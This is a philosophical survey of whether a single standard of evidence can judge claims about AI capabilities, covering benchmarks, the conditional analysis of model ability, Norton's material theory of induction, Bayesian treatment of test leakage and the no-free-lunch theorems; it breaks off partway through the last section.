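# Whether one general standard of evidence can judge claims about what AI systems can do

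## What a capability claim says, and four meanings of "one standard"

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as translate a contract or find a fault in a program. Developers, regulators and users infer a system's capabilities from test scores, trials with people, finished work, and incidents in which the system did something unexpected. Their methods come from computer science, psychology, medicine and the philosophy of science. Researchers disagree about whether one standard of evidence can work for every kind of capability.

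Capability claims range from saying that a model can prove new theorems to saying that it can help a lay person reach the right medical decision or do a software engineer's work. A model here is a program that developers train on data. Most of the debate concerns large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and reply in text. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but nobody can check a patient's decision at home that way, and a software engineer's work includes much that no one writes down as a task. Still, people usually respond to all three claims by first looking for a test score.

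### How benchmarks became the default evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces the practice to disappointment at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funded much early AI work. Researchers had promised machine translation and object recognition within months or a few years. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. The researchers did not deliver what they had promised, the government cut its funding, and DARPA's staff had to work out whether anyone had made any progress.

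The Common Task Framework dates from the late 1980s, when DARPA dropped its grand aims in favour of concrete prediction problems, published data for building models, and scored the resulting models on data not used to build them. A benchmark of this type has a prediction problem, a standard dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the models by score. In MNIST, a well-known example from 1998, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, and the metric is the share of evaluation images that a model gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

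The practice then spread well beyond engineering. Freiesleben and Zezulka list benchmarks in meteorology, medicine, legal studies and sociology. They count the 2024 Nobel Prize for John Jumper and Demis Hassabis as the first for benchmark-driven research, since their protein models had far outperformed earlier methods in a long-running prediction contest. Benchmarks therefore have a strong record of showing whether anyone is getting better at a stated problem, which is what DARPA wanted to know, but whether a model can do a software engineer's work is a different question.

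### Performance and capability

Performance is what a system did on given tasks under given conditions. A capability claim is a claim about what the system can do, including in cases no one has observed. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) illustrates the difference with a maze-solving program. One evaluator reports that it solved, say, 80% of the test mazes. Another reports the largest maze it can reliably solve. Replacing half the mazes with smaller ones would probably raise the percentage, but the largest solvable size would stay the same. The percentage depends on both the program and the test, while the size limit is meant to describe the program alone. The evaluator has to infer that limit from the pattern of successes and failures, which takes some understanding of what makes a maze hard.

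Capabilities closely resemble what philosophers call dispositions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces with the examples of fragility and solubility. A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. A capability claim likewise covers cases that have not occurred, such as theorems nobody has yet posed and patients who have not yet fallen ill, so no list of past results can be equivalent to it. Even the most cautious reading of a benchmark score, that the model would do about as well on new items of the same kind, concerns items outside the test.

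How far the claim goes beyond the evidence varies widely. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might conclude from this score that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The first conclusion is a fairly small step, because the two kinds of problem draw on overlapping techniques, but the second needs much more support. The paper's general rule is that the evidence required grows with the gap between what someone measured and what they claim.

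The inference can also go wrong in both directions. Millière and Buckner, in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call performance "at best defeasible evidence" of underlying competence, since a model may succeed because test items were in its training data, or fail for reasons unrelated to the skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such a failure. Psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken, but a child may fail one because she misreads the question. A language model may likewise fail because it cannot answer in the required format, even if it assigns the higher probability to the right completion.

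Some researchers prefer to define capability without reference to an unseen property. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, which is observable and measured by benchmarks. Two laboratories can therefore run the same protocol and compare results without first agreeing on what intelligence is. However, the resulting claim covers only performance under that protocol. It applies to a patient describing her own symptoms in her own words only if there is a further reason to think that her case resembles the test.

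### The conditional analysis

A model may be able to do something it is not now doing. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) begin with what they take to be practitioners' working definition, that a model is able to do X if it reliably does X under at least some background conditions. These conditions include the wording of the prompt, the settings for sampling an answer and the software around the model. The definition works well for a model that fails under one prompt and succeeds under another.

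A system can do well on a test without having the capability the test is meant to measure. In one hypothetical example, Kevin separates Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because he has memorised the label of every vase in the test, or because he sorts them by state of repair and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Something similar happened with BERT, an earlier language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that a few crude rules, such as saying yes when the sentences shared enough words, could largely account for the scores. When they wrote items on which those rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

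Harding and Sharadin therefore propose a conditional analysis on which, roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More precisely, a model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following holds reliably across the test questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X. "Tried" does not imply a will or a mind, and they offer a behavioural test for it. The output should change when an evaluator changes something that matters to X, but not when the change is irrelevant to X.

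Addition shows how the test works. A model that adds will answer 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", will answer 58 if 23 becomes 24, and will still answer 57 if the question is reworded to ask for the sum of 23 and 34. A model instructed to always answer 57 also gets the first question right, but it still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail the test, counts successes among the rest, and repeats this under several sets of background conditions. Reliable success under any one set is enough to credit the model with the capability, provided the model "tried" on more than a narrow range of questions.

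The best-known objection to analyses of this kind dates from the 1960s, when Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised it against similar accounts of human ability. Suppose a woman has such a phobia of red sweets that she cannot even try to pick one up. She would succeed if she tried, but it still seems false that she can do it. Harding and Sharadin describe a similar case for AI, in which developers train a model so thoroughly not to produce hate speech that no prompt ever gets it to try. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability.

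They can reply by borrowing an amendment from the literature on human ability, which requires that some action be practically open to the model such that, if the model tried it, it would do X. For a text model, they suggest measuring how open an action is by the probability that the model produces text amounting to it. Recasting the whole account in terms of dispositions is less promising, because Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find that theories that treat ability as a disposition to succeed when trying share some of the older analysis's problems.

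The objection hardly matters for a claim about proving theorems, because the model will try when asked, but it matters a good deal for claims that a model is unable to do something harmful. Harding and Sharadin point out that ordinary safety training mostly changes how often a model tries, and that a little further training undoes this change. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) supports the separation with measurements.

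*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* reports that, in experiments comparing systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity, such as aversion to risk, led to predictable differences in how well the systems did on tasks.

A second difficulty bears more directly on whether a single standard is possible. The definition is the same for every X, but to apply it an evaluator must know which changes to a question matter to X. That is easy in arithmetic. In translation, as Harding and Sharadin concede, any change to the input may matter, so the evaluator has no harmless changes to make. In such cases Harding and Sharadin would look for other evidence, including evidence from inside the model.

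### Four forms of claim

People use "can" for at least four different claims, and the same results may establish one of them and leave the others open.

The weakest capability claim is that a system can do something at least once. One verified success is enough, if coincidence is ruled out. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a given task. Below the first, which is close to zero, success is practically impossible. Above the second, higher threshold, the model solves the task reliably. Successes between the two are lucky, but they can still be useful. A model with a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt has a better than 99% chance of finding it at least once in 500 attempts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). A mathematician with a proof checker can throw away the failures, but a lay person with 500 pieces of medical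 advice, a handful of them right, is worse off than before because they can't tell which ones are right.

So the medical claim has to be that the model helps reliably, and reliability needs a stated rate over a stated range of cases. An average is not always enough. Burden, for example, asks what to make of a chess program that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur. The rate that counts as reliable also depends on the capability. Harding and Sharadin note that a single case of hate speech may be cause for concern.

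A claim that one system does better than another, or better than a person, doesn't need an absolute threshold, but it does need a fair comparison. *Agentic Large Language Models* observes that human participants often get instructions and practice trials while the model gets only the question. Giving every model the same prompt doesn't guarantee fairness either, because the prompt may suit one model better than another. Harding and Sharadin would compare each model under the conditions that suit it best. If two systems both score 99%, the test may have been too easy to show a difference between them.

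The hardest claim to establish is that a system cannot do something. If a model's true success rate were 1%, it would fail 300 independent attempts in a row only about one time in twenty, so an evaluator who sees such a run has fair grounds for thinking the rate is lower. But this conclusion applies only to the prompt, tools and settings used in the trial. On the conditional analysis, a model lacks a capability only if it would not succeed under any conditions, and no evaluator can try them all. Mathematical proof can also support a negative conclusion in some cases. Millière and Buckner cite provable limits on what the standard design of language models can compute under various constraints.

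The three example claims are of different kinds. "A model can prove new theorems" is an at-least-once claim that also requires the theorem to be new. The medical claim is about reliability and usually also about comparison, since the person could have decided without the model. Strictly, it concerns what a person can do with a model, which Harding and Sharadin distinguish from what the model can do and set aside. The software engineering claim compares a model with a person across a whole job, and one verified program is a small part of that job.

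### Four things "one standard" may mean

A domain is a field of tasks that share subject matter and ways of checking success, such as mathematics or medicine. Someone who asks for one standard across domains may be asking for any of these:

- One rule of inference: the same rule leads from evidence to conclusion in every domain.
- One kind of evidence: every claim must rest on, say, a benchmark score, or every claim must rest on a controlled trial.
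- One scale of measurement: results from all domains go on a single scale, so that a score in law and a score in chemistry are comparable.
- One level of proof: the permitted risk of error is the same for every claim.

Someone can consistently accept one of these meanings and reject the others. A statistician may hold that everyone should revise beliefs by the rules of probability, but see no reason to require as much proof for a film recommender as for a diagnostic tool. A regulator might require the same level of proof for every claim but accept different kinds of evidence, such as proofs in mathematics and trials in medicine. Someone else might want every result on a common scale of difficulty without caring whether it came from a benchmark or from observed work. People arguing about benchmarks can easily confuse these meanings, because an objection to benchmark scores as the only kind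 of evidence is not an objection to having one rule for reasoning from whatever evidence there is.

The main philosophical dispute is about rules of inference. Universalism holds that good inference from evidence follows rules that apply in every domain. Localism holds that facts particular to a domain justify inferences, so no rule applies in every domain. The philosopher of science John Norton defends localism for inductive inference in general. A middle view uses one form of argument in every domain but requires people to supply and defend its premises locally. Freiesleben and Zezulka's validity conditions, the assumptions that must hold for a given conclusion to follow from a score, are premises of this kind. None of the three views alone determines how strong the evidence from a benchmark is, because a universalist may think a test score is very weak evidence about medical advice, and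 a localist can rely on one wherever the facts of the field support it.

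## The philosophical dispute: universal rules or local facts

An inductive inference reaches a conclusion that its premises don't guarantee. A chemist reasons inductively when she measures a few samples and draws a conclusion about all of them, and so does an evaluator who infers a capability from a test score. The validity of a deductive argument depends only on its form. "A or B" and "not B" imply A whatever the letters stand for, so a reader can check the argument without knowing anything about its subject. For about two thousand years, philosophers have looked for equally general patterns for induction. Universalists think this search can succeed or already has, while localists such as John Norton think it can't.

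### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Both go from "some As are B" to "all As are B", which philosophers call enumerative induction. Chemistry textbooks routinely rely on inferences like the first when they report an element's melting point from measurements on a few samples, but the wax inference is very weak.

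The difference comes from chemistry. Samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons, so two pieces of wax may differ in composition and melt at different temperatures. Norton calls the fact that justifies an inference its material postulate, and he holds that every good induction depends on one. Because such facts hold only in particular domains, he concludes that "all induction is local".

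The fact about elements holds only generally. Some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points, so a chemist who generalises from a few samples of an element takes a small risk. Norton (2014), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, uses this point to answer a common misreading, that he turns every induction into a deduction with a hidden premise. Even if the chemist adds the fact about elements to her argument as a premise, her conclusion may still be false.

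### Why Norton thinks no rule can be both universal and successful

A defender of enumerative induction can add a condition, such as requiring the As to belong to a uniform group. But the world is uniform only in some respects, and the rule must specify which ones. If it mentions facts about elements and mixtures, it is no longer universal. If it doesn't, "uniform" means little more than "such that the rule works". Norton believes that every proposed rule of induction faces this dilemma.

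He supports this with a survey of the main theories and with a more general argument. The survey can't exclude a rule nobody has thought of yet. The general argument, which he develops in his 2021 book *The Material Theory of Induction*, is that an inductive conclusion always goes beyond its premises, so whether the inference succeeds in a given case depends on facts about the world. Deductive rules avoid this problem because the meanings of words like "or" and "not" are enough to justify them.

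Hypothetico-deduction is the view that evidence supports a hypothesis when it follows from that hypothesis. On its own, this rule gives support to almost anything. If a surveyor finds that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, the result follows from Euclidean geometry, but it also follows from Euclidean geometry combined with Freudian psychology, and it surely doesn't support Freudian psychology. The measurement does support Euclid's claim about parallel lines, provided that space has the same curvature everywhere, which Norton points out is a factual assumption. No purely formal test can distinguish claims that belong together from claims that someone has merely listed together.

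One way to repair hypothetico-deduction is to ask what would have happened if the hypothesis were false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would be very unlikely to pass it. Norton agrees that passing a severe test is strong evidence, but he attributes its strength to the facts that make the test severe. In a controlled trial, people are assigned to groups at random, so the treatment is probably the only systematic difference between the groups. Similarly, if a new bulb fixes a lamp, the old bulb was almost certainly to blame, because people know from experience with lamps that changing a bulb rarely fixes any other fault. Norton thinks that outside controlled studies, judgements about what would have happened otherwise are often speculative and sometimes self-serving.

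A supporter of severe testing could accept all of this and still hold, as a general rule, that every claim should survive a test it would probably have failed if false. She would add that only local knowledge can show which tests meet that standard, which makes her position a version of the middle view.

Simplicity looks like a better candidate for a universal rule, because scientists in many fields prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well, but this preference makes sense only if the variables are the right ones. When a straight line and a more complicated curve fit a set of points about equally well, most people choose the line. But a relation that is a straight line in one choice of variables is a curve in another. Astronomers plot the positions of planets against time, not the day of the week. A biologist studying growth would prefer an exponential curve to a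 fifth-degree polynomial that fitted as well, even though the exponential has infinitely many terms when written as a sum of powers, because exponential functions appear in the laws of growth.

The philosopher Elliott Sober independently reached a similar position in his 1988 work on simplicity, which Norton quotes. Sober argues that every non-deductive inference from observations to a hypothesis relies on substantive assumptions about the world, which differ from case to case. An observation supports a hypothesis only relative to some background theory. Parsimony, the preference for simpler hypotheses, is therefore a good guide only where assumptions about the subject matter justify it. Suppose an evaluator attributes a model's high score to "general reasoning ability" because one ability is simpler than forty separate tricks. She needs a reason to think that this model works in the simpler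 way.

Scientists often call replication the gold standard of evidence. Norton regards it as a useful rule of thumb whose force in a given case depends on what else people know about the experiment. Researchers have replicated experiments on the healing power of prayer, but most scientists still give the results no weight. The Michelson–Morley experiment found no effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light. When Dayton Miller repeated it, he reported an effect, and physicists set that failure of replication aside.

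### Probability as a universal rule

Bayesianism is now the leading candidate for a universal standard. Bayesians represent degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by a theorem named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. If H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence, the theorem can take this form:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

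P(H) is the prior probability, or how likely the hypothesis was before the evidence came in. P(E given H) and P(E given not-H) are likelihoods, or how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true or false, respectively.

Norton accepts that Bayesianism is the most general system on offer, but he thinks it is general because it is weak. Let H be the claim that all swans are white, and E the observation that this swan is white. If H is true, E is certain. But Bayes's theorem can't show whether E supports H until someone specifies how probable a white swan would be if not all swans were white. That probability depends on facts about swans and on how the observer came across this one. In Norton's view, each set of inputs produces its own small inductive logic, suited to one domain.

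He also denies that beliefs must always obey the rules of probability. A popular argument that they must is that anyone whose beliefs break these rules would accept a combination of bets certain to lose money. Norton replies that this argument relies on facts about betting that may hold at a racetrack, but it is hard to see what bets would correspond to a cosmologist's confidence in the big bang.

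Norton's most elaborate counterexample, in *There Are No Universal Rules for Induction* (Norton, 2010), is a point mass sitting motionless on top of a frictionless dome of a special shape. Newton's equations allow the mass to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment, in any direction, with nothing to set it off. The equations assign no probabilities to these outcomes.

The chance that a radioactive atom decays within a time T is 1 − exp(−T/τ), where τ is a constant that physicists can calculate from the element's half-life. Using the same formula for the dome would add a physical property that the system doesn't have, even though in both cases the time already spent waiting makes no difference to what happens next. Someone would have to choose a value for τ. A small value would make the mass move almost at once and a large one would probably keep it still for a long time, and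 nothing in the physics of the dome favours either.

Norton therefore proposes a logic with three values for this case: necessary, possible and impossible. Given that the mass is at rest now, motion in the next ten seconds and motion in the next hundred seconds are both possible, and neither is more possible than the other. Unlike probabilities, these values do not add up across separate intervals of time.

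A Bayesian can answer that probabilities can reproduce the three values, with any number strictly between 0 and 1 standing for "possible". Norton replies that the probabilities would then aid calculation but no longer measure support. A subjective Bayesian, who treats the starting probabilities as personal opinions that evidence will gradually correct, may instead pick a value for τ and wait. According to Norton, that doesn't help here because the only relevant evidence is whether the mass has moved. Until it moves, any change in her probabilities is a change of opinion without new support.

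The dome is an idealised object that no one could build, and it refutes only the claim that probability applies to everything. Norton (2021) makes this point in *Author's responses*, replying to the philosopher John Earman, who thinks Norton undervalues Bayesian methods. Norton calls these methods immensely useful but objects to treating them as the default. Anyone who uses probabilities should show that the facts of the case support them.

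Evaluators of language models can often meet this demand for part of their work. A language model usually chooses each word at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so its success rate on a fixed question under fixed settings is a real physical chance, much like a coin's chance of landing heads. The probability that an unfamiliar model "has the capability" is harder to ground, because no random process selects which capabilities a model will have.

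### Can all induction be local?

John Worrall argues in *For Universal Rules, Against Induction* (2010) that Norton's local inductions, if they are any good, involve general principles that need their own justification. This threatens to revive the problem of induction, usually attributed to David Hume. Justifying a rule of induction by its past success uses induction again, and justifying it by another rule requires a third rule to justify the second, and so on. Worrall's own solution is a sophisticated form of hypothetico-deduction.

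He is right that the bismuth inference depends on a generalisation, since "samples of an element generally agree in their physical properties" covers every element. But a principle can be general within chemistry without being a rule for all domains, and this one doesn't help anyone forecast the weather. In his 2014 reply to Worrall and others, Norton adds that the principle has its own support, because chemists and physicists have established that every sample of an element consists of atoms of the same type, mostly in the same arrangement. Justifying these findings takes more science and never leads to a universal rule.

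Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, grants that much induction is local. He trusts *The Wall Street Journal* more than the *National Enquirer* because of what he knows about the two papers. But he points out that a more traditional philosopher of induction will think such a preference derives from more general norms, which don't depend on facts about newspapers. On that view, not all induction can be local.

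Kelly's own objection is about how induction could have started. On Norton's theory, a person who wants to learn something by induction must already know the fact that licenses the inference. Kelly asks what people knew just before they made their first successful induction. They knew what they had observed, whatever follows from it deductively, and perhaps some truths that need no observation. None of this seems enough to support a conclusion about unobserved cases. People learned every material postulate that Norton offers as an example, including the one about elements, with the help of earlier inductions. The first induction would therefore need an earlier one, which is impossible.

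Norton replies that Kelly assumes a strict hierarchy, with simple observations at the bottom and each layer resting only on those below it. In practice, he says, scientists often adopt a hypothesis provisionally, use it to license an inference, and must find support for it later. Once they have found support for all such hypotheses, the facts support one another in many directions, somewhat like the stones of an arch. In his 2024 book, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton admits that this structure contains circles. He argues that a circle is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the facts undetermined, and that scientists correct such cases in the ordinary course of their work. In the epilogue to his 2021 book, he also argues that even if his theory fails to stop the regress, it does no worse than its rivals.

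This reply explains well how a mature science holds together, but it is less convincing about the first step, because it doesn't explain why anyone was entitled to try one provisional hypothesis and not another. Kelly doesn't treat this gap as a reason to reject the theory, since he thinks an account of induction can be good without refuting the sceptic. AI evaluation, however, often lacks the independent support that a mature science has. Atomic physics supports the chemist's principle about elements independently of any melting point. An evaluator who assumes that success on medical exam questions carries over to conversations with patients often has little evidence for this beyond more exam scores.

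Marc Lange makes a related point using historical cases from astronomy and macroecology, the study of large-scale patterns in where species live and how abundant they are. In a 2002 paper on another philosopher's treatment of inductive scepticism, which Kelly quotes, he argues that scientists in "remarkably theoretically barren" circumstances noticed regularities and justifiably extended them to cases they had not examined. If he is right, they made good inferences while knowing very little of what Norton says they needed to know.

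In his 2021 responses, Norton answers a proposal by Alan Baker that is similar to Lange's, though he doesn't discuss Lange. Baker would follow patterns such as "all observed Fs have been G, so the next F will be G" by default until there is a reason not to. Norton objects that a default should usually work, and that this one almost always fails if F and G can be anything. He gives the example of Marie Curie, who concluded from a tiny sample that all radium chloride forms crystals like those of barium chloride. Her sample was also in Paris, and she had prepared it herself, but she didn't generalise those features because she knew from a century of work on crystals which properties carry over.

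The same reply would partly answer Lange. Norton's postulates are facts, and a person can know a relevant fact without a theory to explain it. An astronomer with no theory of why planets move, for example, may still have learned which quantities are worth recording. But if Lange's scientists lacked such facts too, the reply fails, and the localist would have to say they were lucky.

### Whether values and methods matter as well as facts

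Julian Reiss agrees with Norton that there are no universal formal rules of induction, but he thinks that a good induction depends on more than facts. He lists six further "drivers" of induction: theories, idealisations, purposes, ethical values, methodological norms and conceptual norms. Norton replies that the facts of a domain determine whether any such driver may operate there, so the justification ultimately rests on facts. He already counts true theories as facts. Idealisations can be useful when their falsity doesn't affect the conclusion. Cosmologists may assume that the universe is perfectly even when they estimate its past temperature, but not when they explain how galaxies formed, because galaxies grew out of its unevenness.

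Norton discusses the role of ethical values using the fear that the first atomic bomb would set off a chain reaction and destroy the planet. That fear explains why people asked whether it would. It did not change how strongly the physics available to the Manhattan Project's scientists supported their answer, although it properly affected what they should do with that answer. This fits the earlier distinction between a rule of inference and a level of proof. Similarly, fear that a model can help someone make a weapon does not change how strongly test results support that claim, but a regulator may reasonably act on weaker support when the possible harm is greater.

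Reiss has a stronger case on method. Classical and Bayesian statisticians may agree on every observation in an experiment and still disagree about whether it matters when the experimenter planned to stop. Suppose an evaluator keeps running a test until the model's average crosses some threshold. A classical statistician will insist on knowing this, but a standard Bayesian will consider her plan irrelevant once the data are in. Reiss concludes that facts can't settle the disagreement. Norton replies that the agreed facts don't include the ones that would justify either framework, and that perhaps neither is justified in such a case. He doesn't say what the missing facts would be. The evaluator still has to report something, and until those facts are known, it seems she must rely on a norm about method.

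### Are a model's answers like bismuth or like wax?

Norton takes most of his examples from physics and chemistry. The following extension of his theory to AI test scores is not his. An evaluator who has seen a model answer some questions correctly wants to conclude that it would also answer others of the same kind correctly. Like the chemist, she needs a fact that makes the observed cases a good guide to the rest.

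The engineers of a pocket calculator know that it applies the same procedure to every pair of numbers, so a few correct sums are good evidence about all the others, as with samples of bismuth. The exceptions are numbers too long for the display. People who understand the device know where to expect these exceptions, just as chemists know to look out for elements like sulphur.

Developers seldom know this much about a language model. A model may handle two questions very differently even though they look alike to a person. BERT, for example, owed its high scores on a test of sentence pairs largely to word-matching. For BERT, the test contained two types of question, many that word-matching could solve and a few that it could not.

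Many names for areas of testing probably group different things together, as "wax" does. "Medical questions" can cover recalling a drug's side effects, working out a dose, and interpreting a patient's vague account of her pain. A model may be excellent at recall and poor at interpreting what patients say. If most of the questions test recall, a score of 90% is weak evidence of how well the model would handle a conversation with a patient, however many questions there are.

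The design of a test can also supply the missing fact. Suppose an evaluator draws 400 questions at random from a much larger fixed collection, and the model gets 80% of them right. The standard error is about 2 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02), so the model's score on the whole collection is very likely to be between 76% and 84%. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the model works. Similarly, a candle maker could estimate the average melting point of everything in his warehouse from a random sample, even if every candle were made of a different wax. The random draw justifies these inferences, but only about the collection or warehouse being sampled. It doesn't justify conclusions about how well the model would answer patients whose questions are unlike any in the collection.

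So the answer depends on the claim. A claim about how a model will do on new questions from the same source can be as secure as the bismuth inference if the evaluator sampled well and the answers did not leak, but a claim about a broad capability, supported only by a score, is much closer to the wax inference. An evaluator can make both kinds of claim about the same model, just as pieces of bismuth have the same melting point but different shapes.

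Norton's history of chemistry suggests how a few test results might become stronger evidence about what an AI system can do. Before the work of Antoine Lavoisier and his successors, chemists found it hard to tell which properties of a substance would recur in other samples. Once they could identify elements and compounds, they could generalise from very few cases without a new rule of inference. Similarly, if researchers found that a model used a single procedure for all sums of a certain type, a few correct sums would be much better evidence than they are now.

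It also matters who knows the licensing fact. Patrick Skeels has accused Norton of holding two theories, one in which facts justify an induction and another in which only knowledge of those facts does. Norton replies that his one theory answers two separate questions. An inference is good if the licensing fact is true, but people can know that it is good only by establishing that fact. An evaluator who never checked for leaked answers may therefore still draw a good inference, if none leaked. Someone reading her report can't tell whether it is good, and so has reason to ask for the check.

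### A general formula with local inputs

Norton leaves more room for general forms of argument than his slogan suggests. Paul Bartha, who studies reasoning by analogy, wants an account with both formal and factual parts. Norton calls this quite possible and potentially useful in practice, as long as the justification ultimately rests on a fact. When Skeels suggested that a defender of formal rules could also use facts to justify them, Norton replied that anyone who does this has become a material theorist. The middle view is therefore close to Norton's, and the remaining disagreement is about whether one form of argument can serve everywhere. Norton would want a reason for using it in each new domain, and he claims to have proved that every calculus of induction meeting certain minimal conditions is incomplete.

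A small Bayesian calculation shows how the middle view works. Suppose that a model with some capability passes a test with probability 0.9, that a model without it passes with probability 0.1, and that the evaluator starts from even odds. If the model passes, the probability that it has the capability is

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

Now suppose that the answers leaked into the training data, so that a model without the capability passes with probability 0.6. The same pass gives

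0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

The questions, the pass mark and the formula are the same in both cases. In Mayo's terms, the leak has turned a fairly severe test into one that isn't severe. Anyone can check the arithmetic without knowing what the test was about, but to check the 0.1 or the 0.6, one has to know where the developers got their training data, whether the questions were on the internet, and how well incapable models do when they have seen the answers.

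Usually the evaluator isn't sure whether there was a leak. She can average an incapable model's pass rates with and without a leak, weighting each by how likely she thinks that case is. The next table assumes that a leak is equally likely for capable and incapable models and that it doesn't change how often capable ones pass.

| Probability of a leak | Chance that an incapable model passes | Probability of the capability after a pass |
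|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

This is an advantage of a general formula. From a list of facts about the training data, the evaluator could learn that she should be less confident, but not by how much. With the formula, she can also calculate how much a search for leaks would help. If she initially thought a leak was as likely as not, and a thorough search then ruled it out, the value of the same pass would rise from 0.72 to 0.90 without any new test questions.

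A second test is useful only if it adds independent evidence. With no leak, two independent passes raise the probability that the model is capable to about 0.99. With leaks that affect the two tests independently, they raise it only to about 0.69. If one leaked file contains the answers to both tests, an incapable model that passes the first will probably pass the second, so the second pass adds almost no evidence. Whether the tests are independent is another local fact, and high scores on many benchmarks don't establish it.

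The starting odds need support too. If only one model in ten of this type has the capability, a pass on the secure test raises the probability that this model has it to 0.5, and a pass on the leaked test raises it to about 0.14. An evaluator who chooses a starting probability of 0.5 only because she has no idea does what Norton objects to in the case of the dome, because her ignorance of the model isn't a fact about the model. Records of how similar models did on independent checks would be a better basis. If there are none, she can report how many times more likely a capable model is to pass than an incapable one, which is 9 for the secure test and 1.5 for the leaked one, and leave the starting odds to whoever has evidence for them.

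## What mathematical results say about universal methods

In the 1990s, computer scientists proved theorems about machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data. The theorems seem to support Norton's case against universal rules of induction, and many people took them to show that no learning method is better than any other. Other researchers have proved theorems about methods they call universal. The two sets of theorems don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about what the world may be like and which alternatives a method has to match.

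### No free lunch

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, introduce these theorems with an example about oatmeal. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings. Before each breakfast she predicts whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the outcomes of earlier days. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A prediction method specifies one guess for the first day, two for the second (one after T and one after N) and four for the third. With seven guesses in total, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible methods.

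The table counts the wrong guesses that three of these methods make. The second and third methods guess "tasty" on the first day.

| History | Always "tasty" | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Each of the 128 methods makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. The average error rate is therefore (0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1) / 8 = 1/2, which is what she would get by tossing a coin. At every point, half of the remaining histories continue with T and half with N, so neither guess does better on average.

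David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved more general versions for classification, in which an algorithm studies labelled examples and then labels new cases. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between algorithms, researchers train several on part of the data and pick the one that does best on the rest. Wolpert held that anti-cross-validation, which means picking the one that does worst, is just as well justified.

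### What the average assumes

The average of 1/2 gives all eight histories equal weight, which amounts to assuming that a fair coin toss determines whether the oatmeal is tasty. Under that assumption, a thousand tasty breakfasts in a row would be no reason to expect another, so all learning methods do equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, which describes such a world as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

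Wolpert knew about this objection and replied that anyone who prefers a different weighting has to justify it, and that for any two algorithms, as many weightings favour one as the other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this count treats all weightings alike, so it repeats the original assumption, this time about weightings rather than learning problems. Several of Wolpert's critics had accepted his challenge and argued that the real world isn't uniformly random. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think these critics should instead have asked him to defend the uniform weighting. They also see little reason to believe that any probability distribution governs which learning problems arise in the world.

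A weaker statement, which requires no averaging, is that every method that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another such method does well. In the table, "same as yesterday" gets everything wrong when the history is NTN, while a method that guesses N, then T, then N gets everything right. So no method of this type is universal, but some may still be better than others. In certain problems of predicting infinite sequences, the philosopher Gordon Belot has shown that for every computable method there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in other situations as well, so none is the best.

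### Algorithms that take an assumption as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald call an algorithm data-only if its conclusion depends only on the data. Many standard algorithms are model-dependent, meaning the user must also supply a model, such as a set of candidate rules. In choosing a model, the user assumes, roughly, that at least one rule in the set is good enough to be useful for the problem.

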